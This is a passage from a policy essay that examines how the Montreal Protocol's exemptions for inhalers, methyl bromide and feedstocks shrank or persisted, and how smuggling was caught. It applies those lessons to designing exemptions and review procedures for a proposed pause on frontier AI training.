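As the tonnages fell, the parties also made the exemption harder to get. The secretariat's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) reproduces many of the rules. From 1996, governments had to ask applicants to show that they were working on alternatives and teaching doctors and patients about them. A CFC inhaler approved after 2000 counted as essential only if that product itself passed both tests, so a company could no longer rely on the general need for inhalers.

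In 2003 the panel warned that patients would not all switch just because substitutes were on sale, and that national regulators would have to act. The parties responded with *Decision XV/5*, which required any developed country that wanted more CFCs for inhalers after the 2005 meeting to submit a plan with a date on which it would stop requesting them for salbutamol. In *Decision XIX/13* (2007), the parties told the European Community and Russia not to request anything for 2010 or later.

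The Europeans complied, but Russia kept applying for exemptions. In *Decision XXI/4*, the parties gave it 212 tonnes for 2010 and sent experts to find out what was delaying its phase-out. The *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* explains that an international fund had paid for other parts of the phase-out in the 1990s but left out inhalers, and that Russia's two manufacturers still needed $4 million to $6 million for new equipment. Russia hoped to finish by the end of 2012. In *Decision XXV/2*, adopted in 2013, the parties noted the delay "with concern" and authorized another 212 tonnes, with Russia's assurance that it would not apply again.

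Developing countries had to apply from 2010, and that year eight of them received 2,062 tonnes in total. The medical committee had trouble judging some requests because the governments had not supplied enough information, but it recommended amounts anyway out of concern for patients. Some amounts were far too high. The parties authorized 105 tonnes for Iran, and the committee later estimated that Iran would use 2.2. India and Iran did not apply again, and Bangladesh stopped after 2012. The last authorization for inhalers, in *Decision XXVI/2*, allowed China 182.61 tonnes for 2015.

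### When a drug stopped being essential

Regulators withdrew essential status one drug at a time. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made these decisions, and its policy was to keep a CFC inhaler on the essential list until other products adequately served patients (FDA). A single substitute was not necessarily enough, since it might not suit everyone who relied on the old inhaler.

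Salbutamol (albuterol in the United States) lost its essential-use status there at the end of 2008, 14 years after the first CFC-free version went on sale in Britain. In April 2010 the FDA set end dates for seven more types of CFC inhaler, the latest at the end of 2013. The parties to the treaty had authorized no new CFCs for the United States after 2010, so companies making the last of these inhalers had to use CFCs they already had in stock.

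European countries moved at different speeds. *Annex I*, an EU list of drugs for which CFCs were no longer essential, shows that all 27 countries listed had ruled out CFCs for salbutamol. Germany had also ruled them out for all six inhaled steroids on the list, but Britain for only one. If regulators had waited until every drug had a substitute, the exemption for salbutamol would have stayed open because of the rarest products, even though salbutamol had one of the earliest substitutes.

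### What the change cost patients

The new inhalers were often more expensive. In developing countries, local firms made cheap CFC inhalers, and the HFC inhalers that multinational companies imported could cost too much for poor patients. The medical committee reported in 2010 that prices had become more competitive as firms in developing countries began making HFC inhalers. By then it considered CFCs non-essential for salbutamol and one common steroid in most importing countries. APCTT, a UN technology center for Asia and the Pacific, later wrote that affordable alternatives for all inhaled treatments had become available worldwide (*Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs*).

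Scarcity also made the old propellant more expensive. Medical-grade CFCs had cost about $4 to $5 a kilogram, but buyers of leftover stocks paid $12 to $16. At 20 grams an inhaler, the increase was only about 20 cents each. The committee thought the higher price might encourage companies to switch, but it is unlikely to have persuaded many to redesign a product and take it through drug approval again.

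The grace period for developing countries protected poor patients better than the test's requirement that alternatives be economically feasible could have alone. It gave local manufacturers more than a decade to learn from the transition elsewhere. But as a result, the poorest patients were still switching after rich countries had finished.

### The exemptions for rockets

Inhalers accounted for nearly all the exempt CFCs in the United States, but the parties also exempted some chemicals used in aerospace. The 1995 decision covered cleaning and bonding work on rocket motors for the Space Shuttle and the Titan rocket. For 2003, EPA allocated 13.2 tonnes of methyl chloroform to these programs, compared with 3,270 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers (EPA, 2002). The law authorizing this exemption ended it on January 1, 2005.

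Russia received a similar exemption for CFC-113, which its aerospace industry used. This exemption also had to be renewed repeatedly. The secretariat's list of decisions on *Essential uses* includes one for 2007 and another from every annual meeting from 2009 to 2014. The case was simpler than the one for inhalers because it involved one chemical and one industry, with no patients to protect and no need for a health agency to approve a substitute.

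One likely reason is that few companies would gain from developing a substitute. A CFC-free inhaler could be sold to millions of people, whereas a new solvent for Russian rockets had a handful of possible buyers. A small exemption does less damage each year, but because it is small, there may be little commercial pressure to end it.

### Did the inhaler exemption last too long?

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wrote to the EPA in May 2004 to object that the United States was still requesting CFCs for albuterol. The EPA answered that it could not legally treat the drug as non-essential until the FDA had finished changing its rules.

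The drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) made a more detailed complaint about the 2005 allocation, arguing that EPA should give nothing to companies that were not developing alternatives, and less to any company with more than a year's supply of CFCs in storage. It suspected Armstrong of holding "huge stockpiles." GSK was asking the government to cut its competitors' supplies, so its motives were partly commercial. Outsiders could not check its claims because EPA kept the companies' figures confidential.

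EPA replied that nobody can forecast exactly how many inhalers patients will need. It would rather allocate too much than "allocate too few and risk a shortage." Companies did not have to use everything they received, and in 2004 they left 964 tonnes unclaimed, about a third of what the parties had authorized. EPA also reported that stocks had fallen from 1,910 tonnes in 2001 to 1,521 in 2004. It argued that the parties had set the one-year limit only as an objective, which applied to a country's total stocks and not to each company's.

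EPA was right that a shortage would have been worse than an unclaimed allowance, which puts no CFCs into the air. A shortage would also have been slow to fix. The medical committee said that registering a new source of propellant could take up to six months, because manufacturers had to test it in each product and sometimes get a health agency's approval.

GSK had the better argument about stocks. The medical committee, which also counted CFCs from before the ban, put US stocks at almost 3,000 tonnes at the end of 2005. That was more than the 2,645 tonnes US inhaler makers used in 1999, their peak year. In 2005 the parties adopted much the same rule that GSK had proposed, which required governments to limit each manufacturer to a year's supply. The US allocation then fell to 167 tonnes for 2007 (EPA's *Fact Sheet*) and 63 tonnes for 2009 (*Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, 2009). American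 companies used 339 tonnes in 2009, so most of their supply must have come from storage. They could probably have started using up those stocks several years earlier without endangering anyone.

### Why the exemption shrank

Authorizations expired, so an exemption ended unless the parties approved a new one. A government that wanted more CFCs had to make its case again, with newer information about substitutes, and opponents did not need a majority to end the exemption. The yearly review also gave the panel regular chances to bargain. In 2009 the United States requested 67 tonnes for 2011, then lowered its request to 52 tonnes after talking with the chairs of the medical committee (TEAP, 2009). The parties' final list for 2011 included nothing for the United States.

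The limits on tonnage mattered less than they might seem to, because demand in the United States was falling faster than the limits. American companies left a third of their 2004 authorization unclaimed, and in 2009 EPA allocated only 63 of the 282 tonnes it could have. Still, a fixed quantity kept the exemption from growing unnoticed and gave the parties a number to reduce.

In principle, applicants had to prove their need. When Hungary requested 1.75 tonnes for 2005, the panel made no recommendation because the application looked like a company's own request and lacked full information (*Essential use nominations*). EPA applied the same standard in the United States. When the drug company Aventis requested 60 extra tonnes for 2005, EPA granted the portion for American patients but refused the portion for export, because nobody had shown that those inhalers were essential abroad. The standard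 was weaker when a refusal might have left patients in poorer countries without medicine, as with Iran's 105 tonnes.

The procedure would not have worked without substitutes. Russia followed the same yearly procedure as everyone else and had even been told to stop applying, but its authorization stayed at 212 tonnes until its manufacturers were ready to convert. China's authorization fell by four-fifths between 2010 and 2015. The parties could easily refuse Canada's new inhalers because no patient depended on them yet, but they were never willing to cut off Russian patients just because two factories lacked a few million dollars for equipment. Paying for that equipment in the 1990s would probably have ended Russia's exemption years sooner.

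## How ozone exemptions were stretched, and how the treaty was enforced

The inhaler exemption eventually shrank to nothing, but people found ways around other parts of the Montreal Protocol. American farmers legally kept using thousands of tonnes of a banned pesticide each year under a loosely worded exemption. Smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, and factories in China made a banned CFC without claiming any exemption. Tighter wording might have stopped the farmers, but it would have done little to stop the smugglers or the factories.

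### Methyl bromide and its "critical" uses

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill worms, weeds and diseases. Food companies also fumigate mills and stored crops with it. In 1997 the treaty's parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, except for uses the parties accepted as critical.

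*Decision IX/6* set the test for exempting uses of methyl bromide. The government requesting an exemption has to determine that going without the chemical "would result in a significant market disruption." It also has to determine that users have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits their crops and circumstances. The parties approved 207 tonnes of methyl bromide for American turfgrass in 2005, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II*. Growing turf could hardly have passed the stricter test for inhalers in *Decision IV/25*, which concerned health, safety and the functioning of society.

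Both decisions set much the same conditions on new production, including the one about existing stocks, but the methyl bromide decision also requires work on alternatives. The parties asked TEAP to review only the alternatives and the conditions on production. Each government could decide for itself what counted as a significant market disruption.

The US government's *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* defended the looser test by arguing that a substitute that works in one field may fail in another with different soil, weather or pests, and that many substitutes are themselves highly toxic. It also said that many countries had wanted to "phase out methyl bromide, and not agriculture." PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides, had warned that considering economic difficulties would lead to wide exemptions, and said this had happened.

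The United States first requested 9,921 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, or 39 percent of its 1991 consumption, and later asked for more. The parties could not agree on the exemptions at their November 2003 meeting, so they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004. There they approved 8,942 tonnes for 16 American uses, more than half of it for tomatoes and strawberries. They later raised the total to 9,553 tonnes. The table gives the tonnages they approved for several countries, taken from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

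| Year | United States | European Union | Japan | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 4,393 | 748 | 147 | 62 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 689 | 636 | 49 | 53 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 0 | 305 | 38 | 39 |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 0 | 240 | 29 | 19 |
| 2013 | 562 | 0 | 3 | 32 | 13 |
| 2016 | 235 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 5 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The American exemptions allowed a total of about 41,900 tonnes of the banned chemical over 12 years, as much as the country consumed in 20 months at its 1991 rate. The amount fell every year, although neither the treaty nor US law set an end date. Growers had to reapply each year, and the EPA rejected their applications once it found that alternatives would work. For 2016 it turned down Florida tomato growers, California almond growers and the Golf Course Superintendents Association, among others, leaving exemptions only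 for California strawberries and dry-cured ham.

Research made these refusals easier. By the end of 2002 the US Department of Agriculture's research service alone had spent $135.5 million looking for alternatives.

Some small exemptions were slow to disappear, as with Russia's rocket solvents. Australia's stayed at about 30 tonnes for a decade. Canada's last users grew strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government barred the main alternative fumigants because of concerns about groundwater. TEAP (2026) reports that governments last requested a critical-use exemption in 2025 and made no requests in 2026.

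### The dispute over stocks

American companies had built up stocks of methyl bromide before the ban. In its 2003 nomination, the US government predicted that these "limited existing stocks" would probably run out during 2003 and 2004. But according to TEAP, companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, over a third more than the parties approved for all American critical uses in 2005.

At the extraordinary meeting, the parties allowed 7,659 tonnes of new American production and imports for 2005, with the other 1,283 tonnes to come from stocks. EPA authorized the full amount of new supply. It refused to disclose the size of the stockpile and let growers without a critical use buy from it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which had also objected to the inhaler exemption, sued, arguing that these actions violated the parties' decisions.

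In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit replaced an earlier ruling that had dismissed the case because the risk to any one NRDC member was trivial. The judges now inferred that the EPA's rule would cause skin cancer in two to four of the group's nearly half a million members, so they let the case proceed. NRDC still lost, because the court held that decisions by the treaty's parties "are not enforceable in federal court." It reasoned that if those decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let that body amend a treaty without the Senate.

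In December 2006 EPA allowed another 4,300 tonnes of new supply for 2007. NRDC's *Bush Admin. Refuses to Stop Production or "Black Market" in Methyl Bromide Use* (2006) put the stockpile at more than 5,400 tonnes, based on EPA's figures. NRDC challenged the 2007 rule too and lost in January 2008, according to Wiley Rein (2008), the law firm that represented the chemical industry's trade association in the case.

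EPA argued that it could not force private owners to sell their stocks to the growers who qualified. That is a reasonable objection to counting every tonne in storage, but not to publishing the total. The parties did little to get the total published. *Decision Ex.II/1*, which covered 2006, called the exemptions "limited, temporary derogations" and required governments to report their stocks, but let them withhold the figures if domestic law made them confidential.

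By the end of 2014 the old stocks had fallen to 158 tonnes. For 2016 EPA treated 5 percent of this as available, or 7.9 tonnes. It also subtracted 86.3 tonnes that companies had produced or imported under the 2014 exemption but not sold:

234.8 − 7.9 − 86.3 ≈ 140.5 tonnes of new supply

The deduction for unsold supply had a far larger effect than the one for old stocks. EPA also changed methyl bromide's label so that, from 2015, dealers could sell it only for critical or quarantine uses. Because EPA had not imposed that restriction in 2005, growers who did not qualify for an exemption could keep buying from the stockpile for ten years. The falling amounts in the table therefore overstate how quickly American farmers gave up the pesticide.

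A frontier pause would create a similar incentive to stockpile. Companies that saw it coming would hurry to finish their strongest models, which the draft AI treaty would let them keep using. If Congress did not write the conditions for AI exemptions into law, the court's ruling might leave Americans unable to challenge a government that ignored those conditions.

### Quarantine fumigation

The treaty does not limit methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment uses. Quarantine treatments kill pests that an importing country wants to keep out, such as beetles in logs. Pre-shipment treatments rid cargo of ordinary pests shortly before export, to meet official requirements. Governments have to report the amounts but don't need approval. The parties were much stricter about emergency use, which *Decision IX/7* caps at 20 tonnes and requires to be reviewed afterward.

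In 2024 countries reported producing 8,935 tonnes of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment, nearly as much as the parties first approved for American critical uses in 2005. They reported using about 8,000 tonnes. TEAP says use has dropped by about a fifth over the past few years, but the concentration of methyl bromide in the air has roughly leveled off since 2019. TEAP doubts the concentration will fall much further unless countries cut these uses or find other, unreported sources.

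Part of the problem is how governments classify uses. The United States is the only country that counts fumigating the soil of plant nurseries as a quarantine use. Elsewhere this was a controlled use, which growers had to give up as the critical-use exemptions ended. American nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes of methyl bromide for this, according to a 2009 estimate. The amount seems to have fallen since, but TEAP has no accurate figure. Many governments also have trouble telling quarantine uses from pre-shipment uses.

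The exemption meets a real need, since a foreign insect can devastate forests or crops, and an importing country may insist on methyl bromide. TEAP expects some quarantine use to continue for a long time. For pre-shipment, however, it considers heat, cold, irradiation and several other gases safer and at least as effective.

Some countries have cut their exempt use of methyl bromide even though the treaty doesn't limit it. China used about 300 tonnes a year on wooden packaging between 2012 and 2014, but only two tonnes in 2023, because it switched to heat treatment. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024. It tightened its rules on emissions, which led ports to capture the gas after use, and exporters stripped bark from logs or used phosphine instead. But New Zealand also arranged for some cargo to be fumigated on arrival in India, which only moved the emissions. The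 only American producer says it will stop making methyl bromide at the end of this year, which may reduce use in the United States more than anything the treaty requires.

### Chemicals that count as raw materials

Factories use large amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, including modern refrigerants and plastics. The treaty's definition of production, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), leaves out any amount "entirely used as feedstock." Manufacturing converts the feedstock into something else, so in principle very little should reach the air.

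*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that this exclusion assumed that only 0.5 percent of the feedstock would escape and that its use would decline. Both assumptions were wrong. The study puts typical losses at 3.6 percent of production, and feedstock use rose by 163 percent from 2000 to 2024, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*.

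Countries reported 1,947,949 tonnes of ozone-depleting feedstock for 2024. About half was HCFC-22, a refrigerant that does only 5.5 percent as much damage per tonne as CFC-11, the chemical that scientists use as a standard. After TEAP adjusts for such differences, the total is equivalent to 630,928 tonnes of CFC-11. A rough calculation shows how much the leakage rate matters:

- At 0.5 percent: 630,928 × 0.005 ≈ 3,200 tonnes a year
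- At 3.6 percent: 630,928 × 0.036 ≈ 22,700 tonnes a year

The true figure depends on which chemicals leak most. Reimann and colleagues estimate that if losses continue at the present rate instead of 0.5 percent, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later, with a range of six to 11.

Susan Solomon, who helped link CFCs to the ozone hole and co-wrote the study, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*. Her co-author Luke Western says in Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* that larger sources used to mask these emissions. Excluding feedstocks may have been a sensible simplification in 1987, but the parties never set a date for checking whether its assumptions still held.

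An AI pause would have a similar gap if it did not count models that developers train only to help build a permitted product, such as by generating the product's training data. Such a model might never be sold, but its weights could still leak.

### New CFCs disguised as old ones

The smugglers of the 1990s used other gaps in the definition of production. The definition does not count recycled chemicals, so dealers could still trade recycled CFCs after developed countries banned new ones in 1996. Factories in developing countries also kept making new CFCs legally, and developed countries could produce up to 15 percent of their 1986 output to supply developing countries.

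Demand in rich countries remained strong because millions of cars and refrigerators still used CFCs. In the United States, a tax of more than $5 a pound on new CFCs made smuggling profitable even before the ban. Some importers labeled new CFCs, many of them from Russia, as recycled. Customs officers could not use a chemical test to tell new CFCs from recycled ones, because properly cleaned recycled CFCs are identical to new ones. Other importers declared shipments as in transit to developing countries, then unloaded them in American or European ports and sold them there.

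The UN estimated that smugglers traded up to 38,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in the mid-1990s, nearly four times what the world's inhaler makers used. American investigators seized hundreds of tonnes, a small fraction of the total. Customs officials in Miami said illegal drugs were the only smuggled goods worth more.

The United States responded by putting the burden of proof on importers of used CFCs, who had to get approval before each shipment and document which equipment the chemicals came from. A developer might similarly present a newly trained model as one that predates a pause. Governments could make this harder by requiring developers to register their existing models on the first day of the pause, with a digital fingerprint of the weights that inspectors could check later.

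Exempt methyl bromide can also end up in forbidden uses. TEAP reports that recent surveys have found people using it where it is neither approved nor exempt. In 2015 EPA demanded sales records from every known American distributor, partly because someone had misused the gas in a residential building in the US Virgin Islands. A record of each sale is a better safeguard than a national total, which does not show where the gas went.

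### How air measurements exposed illegal CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. By 2010 every country had banned its production for ordinary uses, and governments reported that almost none was being made. Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, so emissions should have fallen slowly as those products wore out.

Scientists can estimate the world's total emissions without visiting a single factory. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere breaks down about 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the air each year. Measurements at remote stations show how much the total changes. The emissions are then:

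emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of the gas, and about 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes that year, people must have released 60,000 tonnes. These round numbers are close to the real ones.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the concentration of CFC-11 had been falling about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. Changes in air circulation could explain only part of the slowdown. The team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, and that the source was probably in East Asia.

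A year later, a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol narrowed down the location using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both recorded higher levels of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain parts of China. By modeling the winds, the team traced these peaks back to where the gas had come from. It found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Much of the world had no stations close enough to show where the rest came from.

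The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them acknowledged using CFC-11. Chinese officials inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase.

The damage depends on how the CFC-11 was used, because foam traps most of it and releases it over decades. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* considers a scenario in which all the new CFC-11 went into foam, which would mean that factories made about six times as much as the measured increase in emissions. If they phased out production over ten years, the ozone layer would recover about two years late. The equivalent estimate for feedstocks, which are legal, is a delay of seven years. The two studies use different models and cover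 different parts of the world, but they suggest that a badly designed exclusion can do more harm than a serious violation.

Air measurements do not always show why a gas is being emitted. A 2024 study found 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of unexplained methyl bromide emissions in China. They could come from illegal use, legal use that officials failed to report, or something else, and TEAP says there has been no further clarification.

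### Reports, licenses and help with compliance

Every party has to report its production, imports and exports each year, including for exempt uses, but the reports are only as accurate as the records behind them. El Salvador used to report about 200 tonnes of quarantine methyl bromide a year, apparently because an agency that buys it for nine countries has its headquarters there. Only countries requesting a critical-use exemption had to report their stocks, and in 2024 TEAP thought that other countries might hold about 1,000 unreported tonnes.

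Partly in response to smuggling, the parties amended the treaty in 1997 to require each country to license its imports and exports of controlled chemicals, whether new, used or recycled. Officials can compare the exporting and importing countries' licenses and investigate shipments that appear in only one set.

If a country breaks the rules, its case goes to a committee of ten parties, and the country can also refer itself. The committee tries to work out a solution and reports to the full meeting. The parties at that meeting can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in controlled chemicals with other members.

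In 1995 Russia told the treaty's other parties that it could not end CFC production by the 1996 deadline. They asked it for a detailed plan, made their support for international aid depend on its progress, and limited its CFC exports mainly to other former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the trade restriction. Donor governments then helped pay Russian factories to stop making CFCs through a World Bank program, and the last factories stopped at the end of 2000. By 2002 the parties accepted that Russia was back in compliance. Ending production also cut off a major source of smuggled CFCs.

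The treaty's Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes in developing countries. By their 2015 deadline, these countries had replaced 91.5 percent of their controlled uses of methyl bromide. TEAP attributes this largely to projects backed by the fund and other aid. The money also gives their governments a reason to cooperate when something goes wrong. The fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 was on the agenda for the parties' meeting this November, according to IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations.

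The treaty also bars its members from trading controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. A country that stayed out could not easily buy CFCs or sell any it made, so staying out offered little advantage. Every country eventually joined. Governments that control the supply of advanced chips could put similar pressure on countries that refused to join an AI pause.

### Why some exemptions shrank and others did not

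The exemptions that ended had a limit on the amount and expired unless the parties renewed them. Those that remain have neither.

| Exemption or exclusion | Limit on amount | Regular renewal | Who approves the use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs for inhalers | Yes | Yes | The parties | Ended after 2015 |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Yes | Yes | The parties | No requests in 2026 |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | No | No | Each government | About 8,000 tonnes used in 2024 |
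| Feedstocks | No | No | Each government | Up 163 percent since 2000 |

The wording of the test seems to have mattered less than the requirement to reapply every year. "Significant market disruption" was a much looser standard than the one for inhalers, and it let the United States start with a very large exemption. But applicants had to bring new evidence each year, and the exempted amount still fell to zero. The looser test probably delayed the phase-out by some years and allowed many thousands of extra tonnes.

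The availability of substitutes is also part of the explanation. Farmers found other ways to treat their soil, whereas a factory that turns HCFC-22 into plastic has no simple replacement for it. But a lack of substitutes cannot explain why pre-shipment fumigation continues, because TEAP considers several alternatives at least as good. A yearly limit would have given exporters and importing countries a reason to adopt them sooner.

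For AI, this suggests giving every essential-use exemption a computing budget and an expiry date. Low-hazard exemptions are harder to cap, since few people would want to ration models that detect tumors. These exemptions could instead lapse after a few years unless the regulator confirmed that the assumptions behind them still held, a check that nobody made for the ozone treaty's feedstock exemption.

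Atmospheric scientists eventually discovered both the illegal CFC-11 and the feedstock leaks, which official reports had not revealed. Regulators of an AI pause could not count on a similar discovery if a government misjudged an exemption or a company lied about one, because training a model leaves no trace in the air that outsiders can sample.

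## Deciding applications to exceed the limits

Some projects are too hazardous for a low-hazard exemption but may still be worth allowing during a pause. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives officials little help with these projects, because its exemption clause does not require anyone to consider whether the world needs the project, whether a smaller model would do, or when the permission should end. The Montreal Protocol's essential-use test covers all of these questions for ozone-depleting chemicals. Regulators would have to adapt it for AI, partly because an inhaler uses up its CFCs, whereas people can copy a trained model and run it indefinitely.

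### The exception in the 2014 pause on virus research

The US government once had to write an exception into a pause on dangerous research. In 2011 scientists revealed that they had made forms of a deadly bird flu that spread easily among ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Virologists agreed in early 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted more than a year, according to KAXE's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals.

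According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), scientists could still test naturally occurring viruses unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also grant an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security." *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* stresses the word "urgently," which excluded research that was necessary but not urgent. It also notes that the pause applied to every federal agency, so scientists could not take a blocked project to another agency.

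Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the pause stopped 21 projects and that NIH later funded 10 of them through case-by-case exemptions. That is a high share for exemptions that required urgent necessity. The pause may have covered too much, or officials may have applied the test loosely. The person who could grant an exemption was not neutral, because they ran the agency that paid for the research.

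NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and began using eight criteria to review such projects. One required that no safer method could answer the scientific question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that some questions are so narrow that only the dangerous experiment can answer them. An example is whether one particular strain of flu could easily evolve to spread among ferrets. A scientist who asked that question would always meet this criterion. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, argues that the criterion overlooks different experiments that would promote the same values. On this view, reviewers could compare the ferret experiment with, for example, vaccine research that might protect as many people.

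### Five questions for an applicant

An applicant should first have to show that the need is real. AI developers could exploit the loophole that Lipsitch describes by claiming to need "a model that scores 90 percent on this test," since only building the model would meet that need. An application should instead name a result that matters to people outside the company, such as a treatment for a particular infection. The applicant would also have to show that the main obstacle is a lack of AI. If promising drugs are already waiting for funding for clinical trials, a better model will not get them to patients sooner. Lost profits should not count as a need, because the methyl bromide exemptions showed how much a test of market disruption can allow.

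Reviewers would then ask whether an existing or smaller model would be good enough. The applicant should have tried the best permitted models on the task and trained small pilot models to see how results improve with more computation. Improvement is usually gradual, so a run slightly above the limit will seldom achieve something that a run just below it cannot. Because the applicant benefits if the permitted models fail, an independent team should try them too.

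If only a larger run will do, reviewers should next check whether the applicant has kept the computation to a minimum. The compute budget should include failed runs, post-training and any training data that other models generate. Reviewers should not rely on the FLOP count alone. A company could reduce it by inventing a more efficient algorithm, which a pause is meant to discourage, or by distilling a frontier model, which might give the new model general abilities it does not need. Reviewers should first look for unnecessary data and a larger model than the task requires.

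The conditions on the work have to match the model's most dangerous ability, as they would for any model in the same tier. An applicant that cannot protect the weights should not get permission, however great the need, because society may need the work without needing that applicant to do it. The same reasoning applies to the Montreal Protocol, under which a society may need a medicine without needing a particular factory to make it.

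Permission to exceed the limits needs an end date. The applicant should say what could replace the exempt model and what steps it will take toward that replacement.

### Who should apply, review and decide

Under an international pause, a company should apply to its own government, which would reject weak cases and formally nominate the rest, as governments did for inhalers. This would make the government answerable for the claims it passes on. Technical reviewers would then publish a recommendation, and a separate official or council would decide. The agency that pays for a project should have no vote on its application.

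The people best able to judge an application will often have worked for the applicant or hope to. Lifland and colleagues warn that AI companies will press assessors to find their models safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. They also point out that corruption is easier to catch when a rule depends on measured computation than on an expert's judgment. Reviewers should therefore agree on numerical targets with the applicant before seeing any results. A reviewer who recommends approving a model that missed its targets would have to explain why in public.

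All applicants could pay into a common fund for reviewers' salaries, so that no reviewer's income depended on one company. Amodei now wants a law to require evaluators who work inside the companies. Their evidence would be valuable, but people who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share its outlook, so others should make the recommendation.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a useful way to divide the work. Public bodies with security clearances would test models for the most serious risks, because this testing requires access to the weights. Accredited private firms could audit a developer's security and management under public oversight.

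Competitors can also help regulators assess applications. GlaxoSmithKline had a commercial motive for attacking its rivals' CFC allocations, but it was largely right about their stocks. If regulators published a summary of each application, a rival company or a university could offer a smaller model that does the same job.

Emergencies would need a faster procedure. If attackers were breaking into hospital computer systems, an official could approve defenders' use of an existing restricted model within hours, and reviewers could examine the decision afterward. Large training runs have less need for fast approval, because they take weeks and would rarely finish in time to help.

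### Safety research

Researchers who study how to keep AI under control have an obvious claim to an exemption, since most supporters of a pause want it to give these researchers time. But safety work often makes models more capable. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something its user did not intend, but also makes it a better product. A model that can find hidden flaws in another model's code is useful to a safety team and to anyone writing software. Even a study of how a model reaches its answers may show engineers how to improve those answers. A researcher's motive does not change what other people can do with the result, so an auditor would have to predict those uses before the work was finished.

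Lifland and colleagues would avoid that judgment by making companies publish the code and outputs from the computation reserved for safety. The reserved share would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities. It would rise to perhaps 25 percent if the arrangement advanced safety more than capabilities.

If companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less informative about frontier systems. The proposal would therefore let companies withhold some code that regulators had approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions, but they would have to publish any progress on capabilities.

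Some benefit to capabilities would remain. In one of their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that devoting 25 percent to safety advances capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent to them directly. Since their plan leaves 5 percent for capabilities research, this would double the effective amount of that research.

The publication rule could also backfire under a frontier pause. It discourages a company from seeking an advantage over its rivals, but a pause has to prevent progress by everybody. If a safety team published a much more efficient way to train models, it would help anyone with a small, unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues would ban the publication of such research. A safety exemption should therefore require researchers to show their results to the regulator before publishing them. The regulator could then hold back methods that make training more efficient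 and release the rest.

A pause that started now would leave safety researchers with very capable models whose failures nobody fully understands. Most safety work could use those models and would need no permission to exceed the training limit. Opponents of a pause sometimes argue that safety research would stagnate without stronger models. They can point to the years before 2020, but researchers then had no general-purpose models to experiment on and relied heavily on theory. Applicants who wanted a stronger model should have to name a problem that does not appear in any existing model and explain why studying it would justify the risk of building the stronger one.

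Work that protects society from AI may be easier to approve than work on the models. Outsiders can check the result of a project to repair hospital software, for example, and the project need not produce a more capable model. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that when automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, companies should move resources either to spreading the use of existing AI or to making further automation safer, including by improving society's defenses.

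### A single international laboratory

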